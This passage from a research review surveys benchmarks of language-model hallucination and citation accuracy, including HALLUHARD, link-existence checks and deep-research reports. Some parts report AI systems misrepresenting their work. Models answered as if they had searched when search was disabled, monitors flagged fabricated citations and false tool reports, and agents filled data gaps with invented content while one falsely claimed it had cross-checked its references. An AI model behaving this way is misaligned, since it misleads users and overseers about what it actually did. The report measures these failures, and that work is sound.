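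Neither the May card nor the September one gives an error rate for ordinary traffic. The relative improvements suggest that ChatGPT now makes fewer everyday errors than it did with GPT-5.2, but they don't show how many fewer. Anthropic's hallucination figures for Claude Mythos Preview, collected in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, come from question sets, so they measure something too different to compare with OpenAI's traffic rates. One of these sets, ECLeKTic, covers 12 languages and draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when they were collected.

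### When the search tool fails

A model that can't reach the web may answer as if it had searched. OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing, then disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. A judge classed o3's response as deceptive in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking's in 11%. In a later version of the test, OpenAI measured how often a model's final message failed to mention that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra.

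These tests force a failure that may be rare in practice. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI also used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning on a large sample of real traffic. The monitors classed 1.6% of the sample as deceptive, a category that includes fabricated citations, false reports of what a tool returned, and final answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. This figure isn't an error rate, because it excludes honest mistakes.

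### Hard questions with required citations

Fan and colleagues designed HALLUHARD to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (more than 1,000). Experts in each field reviewed the questions. One research question is about how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. For one programming question, the model has to name five Scala libraries that do a particular networking job.

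Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, another model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and writing a natural follow-up. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

Outside programming, the judging works claim by claim:

1. A model extracts individual claims from each answer, along with the source cited for each, and the researchers sample up to five claims per answer.
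2. For each claim, the judge runs up to five rounds of web searches and opens the most promising pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and, separately, whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In the paper's example, a model cites the article that introduced SimpleQA and states that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The article exists, but it restricts the test to questions whose answers don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the source existed would have accepted the claim. SAFE, a widely used earlier judge, reads search-engine snippets instead of the full text, so it can miss evidence in a table or a footnote.

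The marking is strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and a citation fails if a single detail is wrong, such as the year. A reference failure therefore doesn't always mean that the source was invented. But some rules favour the model. A statement of uncertainty about what a source contains doesn't count as a hallucination, and neither does a claim whose source the judge can't open for technical reasons.

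To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while SAFE matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%. Because the sample is small, the 87.9% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The judge's 12% error rate on content distorts the results much less here than it would on everyday traffic, because failure rates here are high. If the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, a reported content failure rate of 52% is almost exactly right, and one of 30% should be about 23%.

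With search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These averages combine two measures. The judge checks individual claims in most subjects, but in programming it marks each answer as a whole, looking for packages and functions that don't exist. Excluding programming, the average rate fell from 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

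The effect of search varied a lot by field. On medical guidelines, Opus's error rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 74.0% to 48.8%. In programming, search roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Opus's rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these figures are better evidence of which errors remain after a search than of today's error rates. The paper has no search results for Google's Gemini because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search tool returned.

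### Real sources that don't support the claim

On research questions, search cut Opus's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%. A claim with a bad reference normally fails on content as well, so these categories overlap. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't fully support them:

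| Research questions | Reference fails | Real source, claim not fully supported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. It cited real sources that didn't support its claims about as often with search as without it. Opus did this half as often with search, but such claims still made up about three quarters of its remaining failures. A reader who only checks that the sources exist will catch few of these errors.

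Fan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the search tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model could therefore find the right paper, see its title and perhaps a summary, and then write about details it had never read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open. Some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read rather than reading them more carefully. A tool that opened PDFs might narrow the gap considerably.

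### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes, which the models reread with the rest of the conversation before each answer. In the research conversations, models later repeated between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the highest share, 34 of 166, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

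Repetition on this scale can explain only part of the rise, at least for models like Opus. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In the legal conversations, for example, the researchers told the model playing the user to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, which pushes the conversation towards details that fewer sources cover. In programming conversations, hallucination rates fell. These conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up.

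A separate experiment asked models 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a work by the artist Abir Karmakar, or the identifier of a paper with six citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that don't exist. Models were more likely to abstain when the subject was invented and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that models can detect when a title is absent from their training data, as an invented one would be. A real but obscure title may appear there enough to make the question seem answerable, but not enough to supply the answer.

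This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess when a guess has some chance of being right. It also means users can't test whether a chatbot invents facts by asking about something made up, because a model that correctly reports having no information about an imaginary mountain may still invent details about a minor painter's work. Similarly, in the programming results, hallucination rates were generally lower in Python, which is very widely used, than in less common languages such as Elixir.

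### Why one model can have both rates

The subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap between the two tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI measured an error rate below 1% on legal and regulatory prompts from ChatGPT with browsing on, while 35.6% of the model's claims on HALLUHARD's legal questions failed with search on. OpenAI doesn't specify in the text whether its rate is the share of claims or of answers with errors, but it is presumably the share of claims, since 5.8% of all answers contained a major error.

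Part of the gap comes from what each judge counts as an error. OpenAI's judge looks for factual errors, so it passes a true statement with a poor citation, while HALLUHARD's judge fails it. HALLUHARD also instructs models to cite factual claims, so they can fail on citations that an ordinary ChatGPT answer may not include.

But the strict citation rules can't explain all the failures. In programming, HALLUHARD's judge ignores citations and checks whether the packages and functions in the code exist, which is close to an ordinary test of truth. With search on, 15.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's programming answers still failed. HALLUHARD also targets obscure papers and less common programming languages, so its questions are harder than most ChatGPT traffic.

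To estimate how rare such questions would have to be in everyday use, suppose that both tests counted the same errors, and that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 46% of its claims wrong on questions like HALLUHARD's and none wrong on other questions. An overall error rate of 0.8% would then mean that fewer than 2% of the claims in ChatGPT's answers came from questions like HALLUHARD's. Because HALLUHARD counts more kinds of failure, the true share could be several times higher and still fit both results.

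The everyday rate greatly understates how often people who do ask such questions will get an answer with an error. The ten answers that the students checked contained about 12 claims each. If 30% of claims fail, as they did for Opus 4.5 with search, and the failures are independent, 99% of answers of that length would contain at least one failed claim. The share would be lower if failures cluster in certain answers, but only extreme clustering would bring it near the 5.8% of everyday answers in which OpenAI's judge found a major error.

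Neither test records omissions, and HALLUHARD's judge would pass an accurate summary of a medical guideline that a newer one has replaced.

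## How reliable are the citations and claims in deep-research reports?

Most links in deep-research reports open, and most lead to a page on the right subject. The pages support the claims they are cited for much less reliably. In most tests, a judge comparing claims with their cited sources finds that roughly 20% to 60% are unsupported. Software can automatically check whether thousands of links open, but checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading it.

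### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that models had invented 3% to 13% of links and that 5% to 18% didn't open. This main finding is based on about 23,000 of the roughly 221,000 links they collected. Ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave those 23,000 links in answer to 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

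To test each link, a program requests the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the program looks up the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Rao and colleagues count the link as stale if the archive has a copy from any date, because the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it has none.

| System | Links | Did not open | Did not open and not in the archive |
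|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% |

The test's main weakness is that the archive hasn't saved every page. If a real page disappears before the archive copies it, the test counts the link as invented. Rao and colleagues still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that blocked automated visits as failures. But when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so this choice can't have hidden many invented links.

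The size of the problem depends on how much the archive misses. Let n be the share of links that fail, s the share that fail but have an archived copy, and a the share of vanished real pages that the archive saved. Then

invented links = n − s / a

If the archive saved 80% of vanished pages, the rate for OpenAI's agent falls from 3.5% to about 1.9% and the Claude models' rates fall to about 2%, but Gemini Deep Research's rate falls only from 13.3% to 12.0%. Gaps in the archive could therefore account for much of the lowest rates but very little of the highest. They also can't easily explain the results for the four OpenAI search models. Roughly 110 of these models' links failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If the links had pointed to real pages that later went offline, the archive would probably have saved some, so these models may have written addresses from memory instead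 of copying them from search results.

OpenAI's deep-research agent invented a smaller share of its links than any of OpenAI's search models, while Google's invented links at nearly three times the rate of the same Gemini model with plain search. When the systems are pooled, 10.7% of deep-research links were invented, compared with 4.8% for plain search, but Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research links and so weighs heavily on that figure. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, and that an agent without this restriction may combine parts of several addresses into a new one. They couldn't check this from outside the companies.

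The number of invented links also depends on how many links a report contains. Gemini Deep Research averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 per report, with one or two invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro with plain search averaged 16 per answer, with fewer than one invented.

The other 168,000 links came from three search-mode models answering questions from experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues took these links from the records of each model's search tool, which can include pages that the model consulted but didn't cite. A dead link in those records is more likely to come from an out-of-date search index than to have been made up by the model. Overall, 8.2% of the links failed, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate varied most across fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

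Broken links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that labels a link as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. They let three models call it while answering 435 of the expert questions and replace any links it flagged. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. The program labeled between 10% and 20% of the three larger models' links as unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. It also can't detect when a model replaces a dead link with a live page that is irrelevant to the claim.

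### Working links to the wrong paper

Checking only whether cited sources exist can miss most of the bad citations. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three openly available Chinese models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) on unsolved questions from biomedical research. Each model could make up to ten rounds of queries to ten biomedical databases and registries. Of their 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to a record that doesn't exist. But a model judge found that 15.9% of the real ones led to a paper that didn't support the claim. In one case, a model stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited an article number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the article number belonged to a study of eye disease.

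The main reason so few of these citations failed the existence test may be that PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so most numbers in its range belong to a real article. A model that misremembers a PubMed number therefore usually links to somebody else's paper, while a misremembered web address usually gives a dead link. Some of the wrong papers Jeong reports may therefore come from the same kind of mistake that Rao and colleagues count as a hallucinated link. Clinical trial registries leave many more numbers unused, and most of the nonexistent records GLM-5.1 cited were trial numbers it had supplied from memory.

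The systems also differed, since Jeong's models queried databases that return exact identifiers and Rao's searched the open web. Above all, the two main figures measure different things. Rao's test passes any link that opens, whatever the page contains, so 3% of a report's links could be invented and another 16% could lead to the wrong page.

The 15.9% rate of unsupported citations depends on which model judges them and on whether partial support counts as a failure. The judge was GLM-5.1, one of the three tested models, though it rated its own citations worst. When Jeong repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the rate was 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate of 16.1%. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and no medical experts have yet checked the results.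 These rates don't count partly supported citations as failures. GLM-5.1 found full support for only 37% of citations and partial support for 47%. Nearly two thirds would have failed under HALLUHARD's rule for legal claims, which fails any claim that its source supports only in part.

### Does the page support the claim?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in their own research agent, so their results describe the models rather than the companies' deep-research products. The agent searched the web and wrote reports with links. The study checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts, using a model to judge the last two. To calibrate that model, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments on facts by hand, which is enough to find systematic mistakes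 but can measure its accuracy only to within several percentage points.

For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of claims that passed the third check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three openly available models often failed to produce a report with citations. The sample was probably small. The questions came from a pool of 130, but the published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model, not 130.

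Onweller and colleagues call the third measure factual accuracy, but it tests whether the cited page supports the claim. A true claim fails if the page doesn't contain it or if the judge is unsure. The marking is stricter still because a citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even those the model wasn't citing it for. The judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the judge of facts had the same limit, it would have failed claims that the model took from further down the page.

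A second experiment varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and other uses of the agent's tools) for two models. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues report an average fall of 42%, by which they mean percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 fell 22. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and it lost only 9 points between 10 and 100. An agent that makes only two calls can't read much, so the two-call figures are probably based on few citations. At every depth, more than 90% of links opened and led to relevant pages.

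Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, with models mixing up facts as the number of pages grows. The fall could also occur because longer runs change what the model writes. After two calls it may repeat a few sentences from one page, while after 150 it may make comparisons and generalizations that no single page fully supports. A longer report can also have a lower share of supported claims but more of them in total. If a short report has 11 supported claims out of 14 and a long one has 40 out of 100, the long report contains more well-sourced information but also many more errors.

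The companies' own products vary even more. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used browser scripts to ask nine public systems 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were about contested issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5 broke each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgments. The table shows the deep-research systems and GPT-5 in search mode.

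| System | Statements per answer | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 142 | 79% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 53 | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30 | 58% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 24 | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with search | 35 | 31% | 59% |

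Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but GPT-5 with search falls below that range, and they give Gemini's figure as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. GPT-5's citations were much more accurate with deep research than with ordinary search. The experiment on tool calls by Onweller and colleagues might suggest the opposite, but they ran every model in the same general-purpose agent, whereas OpenAI built its deep-research product for this task.

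A GPT-5 report was long enough to have about 200 citations, so even with 79% citation accuracy, around 40 didn't support the statement they accompanied. About 15 relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

The last column is less trustworthy than the one before it. The average Perplexity report had about seven statements that the judge considered relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, few reports had even one relevant statement with support. Yet the average report also had about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. Nearly all the accurate citations must therefore have been attached to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant. The very high rates of unsupported statements for Perplexity and Copilot may result more from how the judge sorted statements than from how well the systems used their sources.

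The judge's verdicts on support were also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.62 to human verdicts on 100 pairs of statements and sources. If half of the pairs were supported and the judge erred equally in both directions, it would have agreed with people about 81% of the time. Correcting for this error rate would raise GPT-5's score from 79% to about 97% and leave Gemini's at 50%. The gap between the best and worst products could therefore be wider than the table shows. But GPT-5 was judging its own reports, and if it favoured them, its lead would be exaggerated.

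A citation can pass all these tests even if the source is poor. OpenAI's o3 deep research, for example, relied mainly on a third-party news site to describe Apple's Face ID, although Apple publishes its own security paper on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

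### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Checking one claim against one page also misses conclusions that go beyond what the sources jointly show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call drawing such conclusions "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all with web search and all newer than the models in the other studies. They also tested Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The questions came from four sets of research tasks, with up to 125 reports per system.

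A model picks out a report's main conclusions, usually six or seven. For each one, an agent searches the report's sources for supporting passages, and a second agent looks for passages that limit or contradict the conclusion. A judge compares the conclusion with both sets of passages and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). One report concluded that an image generator built on tokens, units similar to the word pieces in a language model, looked more promising than one built on Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited showed a token-based model winning in human ratings but losing to a Stable Diffusion model on an automated test.

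Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the question set, that applied to 25% to 27% of Sol's conclusions, 23% to 32% of Luna's, 45% to 54% of Opus 5.5's, 46% to 60% of Sonnet 5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Scores of 5, which include conclusions with no basis in the sources, made up no more than 2% of any commercial system's conclusions. The more common problem was a conclusion that left out a condition or a conflicting result.

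Systems may overstate partly because they cite pages they haven't read. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues find that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna was one of the two systems that overstated least, so unread sources can't explain the differences between systems. Gemini drew on two to five times as many documents as Sol or Luna and wrote the longest reports. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. The test uses only the sources that a report cites, so it can't show whether a conclusion ignores evidence that the agent never found.

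### Where errors begin

A finished report seldom shows whether an error began in the plan, the reading or the writing. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed whole runs from the plans, notes and links that agents display as they work. They treat a run as a repeated loop in which the agent plans, searches and summarizes, and they sort failures into four types:

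- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that no page it retrieved supports, or cites the wrong page for it.
- Noise-induced: it retrieves useful evidence but neglects it in favour of less useful material.
- Intent: it misinterprets the question or never works on part of it.
- Propagation: it bases a later step on an earlier false claim.

In the Harrow Bridge example, an agent makes a grounding error if it gives a weight limit that no page contains. If it retrieves the page about the night-time ban but ignores it, the failure is noise-induced. The agent makes an intent error if the haulier asked about Sunday crossings and it never looks into them. Propagation occurs if the agent misreads the limit as 18 tonnes per axle and then searches for trucks with more axles.

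The benchmark built on this scheme, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions meant to provoke errors, so its error rates are likely to be higher than those in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues ran two open research agents on a larger pool of questions and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucinations. They made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable questions so that they no longer had an answer. Five of the six agents tested are commercial products, and the sixth is an open system from Salesforce.

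| Agent | Claims that no retrieved page supports | Claims that cite the wrong page | Parts of the question not addressed | Steps built on an earlier false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11% | 11% | 19% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 10% | 12% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11% | 11% | 11% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15% | 13% | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 11% | 21% | 28% | 0.9% |

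The first two columns total 22–23% for each of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen. These rates cover notes made during the run as well as the final report. The third column measures a kind of omission, which most citation tests ignore. OpenAI's agent had the second-highest rate of unsupported claims but was by far the best at covering the whole question, which checking its claims against their sources would not reveal.

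The table's low propagation figures count only planned steps. To see how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues also linked each false claim to any earlier false claim that implied or supported it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the run. The researchers call this a domino effect and recommend correcting errors early.

Early errors would be more likely to lead to others even if agents were equally error-prone throughout a run, because more steps follow them. If errors arose evenly over a run, and each error's chance of leading to another were proportional to the length of the run remaining, the first third would produce 5/9, or 56%, of the errors that lead to others. The observed share is close to that, so it doesn't show that Gemini and OpenAI make more mistakes early on. Correcting early errors would still help, since each one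 can affect more of the report. The links between errors are only possible dependencies, since two similar false claims may both come from the same misleading page.

Agents also used much less of what they retrieved late in a run than of what they read first, even when the later material was more relevant. They tended to ignore information that few passages contained. Among groups of passages of similar relevance, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. If ten pages include a bridge's weight limit and only one includes its night-time ban, the report is more likely to omit the ban.

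In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace most errors to the final stage, when the report is assembled. They studied three open systems that divide the work among several agents. Searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Using 20 research questions, they compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of these were statements unsupported by the material it had received. The rest were citation faults, such as a missing link or reliance on a note that had no source.

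The components that summarized one page at a time were the most reliable, with mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. An AI-Q component that summarized all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. This suggests that combining sources is harder for these systems than reading a single one, and it fits the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found. AI-Q's researcher, which runs on a small model, had a higher error rate of 71%, though not everything an agent writes ends up in the final report.

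These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues. In the same run, an early false claim can shape later searches, and the orchestrator can then lose the links to good sources. Hirsch and colleagues also count missing citations as errors, which naturally arise in the writing. Their judge matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. But two changes based on the diagnosis, telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited notes and giving it passages from the sources instead of the researchers' summaries, increased the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percentage points.

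### Filling gaps instead of admitting them

Some errors begin when an agent can't find what the user asked for. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, created FINDER, a set of 100 detailed research tasks, and used about 1,000 reports to classify failures into 14 types. The most common type, at 19% of all failures (not of all claims or reports), was professional-looking invented content, such as made-up data, methods or case studies. Insufficient searching was second, at 16%, and the two tended to occur together.

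In one task, Perplexity's agent was asked to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors using bibliographic databases. It planned 11 chapters, found that it couldn't get the data, and filled in the chapters anyway. Kimi K2 wrote that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023, although private investors don't generally publish such figures. Another agent listed 24 references and stated it had cross-checked them all, but several of the links were dead or led to entries that don't exist.

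Zhang and colleagues call this strategic fabrication, but they classified the failures from the agents' outputs, which can't show whether the fabrication was strategic. The tasks also encouraged fabrication. One asked for a paper of at least 6,000 words with at least 30 peer-reviewed references, and others asked for interviews with experts, which the agents couldn't conduct. An agent that admitted it couldn't conduct them would have failed part of the task, so an invented answer could look better than an admission, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

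Some of the details reported as invented may also be real. Language models did much of the initial classification, with the help of written failure analyses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro labels Obsidian Bases, a feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's invention, and dates in July 2025 as false future events. Obsidian did release Bases in 2025, and the paper appeared that December. Gemini seems to have classified events after its training as fabrications.

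The 25 unanswerable questions in DeepHalluBench give cleaner evidence because the right response is to report that there is no answer. Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and gave credit if either response was right. Gemini's agent got none right, Grok's got 8%, OpenAI's 28% and Perplexity's 32%. Qwen's agent got 72% and Salesforce's 80%, but neither correctly answered any of the 25 similar questions that did have an answer. An agent that always reported no answer would also get zero on those questions, and would get 100% on the unanswerable ones. OpenAI's agent was the most balanced of the six, with 28% on both sets.

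## How do model family, reasoning and search tools change the error rate?

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Grok 4's error rate on questions about the day's news rose from about 3% to 49% when they switched off web search. The model, questions and marking stayed the same, so search made the difference. Few published comparisons are this well controlled. Many of the error rates that people compare come from tests with different questions or scoring, so an apparent improvement from search or a new model may come from an easier test.

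### Search on and off

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes a test that varies only whether the model can browse. Each model answered prompts from LongFact and from FActScore, a public set of requests for biographies of notable people, with browsing on and with browsing off. The grader, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

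In both settings, gpt-5-thinking's claim-level error rate was less than a fifth of o3's. Models in the GPT-5 family can get as little as 1% of their LongFact claims wrong without browsing, so browsing can lower that rate by one percentage point at most. If gpt-5-thinking's rate was about 1%, o3's was more than 5%, and switching from o3 to gpt-5-thinking lowered the rate by at least four times as much as adding browsing could. o3 graded both models' answers, so if it missed more errors in its own, the real gap was wider.

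Search matters much more for news than for LongFact's well-documented subjects. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from BBC articles published the same day. On questions from the BBC's US and Canadian service, disabling search lowered accuracy by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 points (Grok 4). Models without search still got between 51% and 61% right, partly by luck. With five options per question, a model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would get about 57% right.

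Search can reduce one model's errors and make no measurable difference to another's on the same questions. When Fan and colleagues turned on search for HALLUHARD's legal questions, the share of failed claims fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 but went from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With at most 1,500 claims in each condition, the margin of error on a difference is at least 3.4 points, so GPT-5.2's 2.1-point rise could be chance. Each model had the same opening questions and judge with and without search, but the follow-up questions could differ.

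### "9.6% with browsing, 47% without"

People often quote these two figures as GPT-5's hallucination rates with and without search. Both appear in OpenAI's system card, and both describe gpt-5-main, the fast model, but they come from different tests:

| | 9.6% | 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions |
| Browsing | On | Off |
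| What the rate divides | Wrong claims by all claims | Wrong answers by all questions |

Subtracting the error rate on ChatGPT prompts with browsing from the rate on SimpleQA without browsing overstates the effect of browsing, because the ChatGPT prompts are much easier. A valid comparison would need results for ChatGPT prompts with browsing off or SimpleQA with browsing on.

With search, gpt-5-thinking's error rate on SimpleQA falls from 40% to at most 5%, an even larger proportional drop than the mistaken pair of figures suggests. The effect is probably much smaller on everyday prompts, as estimated earlier. Search doesn't cut errors by a fixed proportion, because the gain depends on how much of the information a question requires is missing from the model's training.

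### Different models, one search engine

Comparing companies is harder than comparing settings, because each company's chatbot comes with its own search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by giving 15 models the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of how to use it. The search part of this four-part Google benchmark has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*) or adding up three Olympic boxers' birth years. Three people checked that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

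A Gemini model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows nine of the models, with the two columns of wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 4.3 |
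| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 4.5 |
| o3 | 74.8% | 7.3% | 17.9% | 19.3% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 11.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 10.3% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% | 12.5% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% | 26.9% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 28.3% | 3.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro got the most questions right, but the two Claude models got fewer wrong. Sonnet's row is less certain than the others because the main leaderboard lists its accuracy as 74.5%. More searching was not associated with a better score, and Gemini 3 Pro searched less than GPT-5, Grok 4 or Claude. Onweller and colleagues also found that cited pages supported agents' claims less well when the agents could make more tool calls.

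A model's version mattered as much as the company that made it. The best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within 11 points of each other, but Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points, and GPT-5.1 did 15 points worse than the older GPT-5. Settings such as reasoning effort may account for some of that drop. A company's reputation from one model is therefore poor evidence about its next model.

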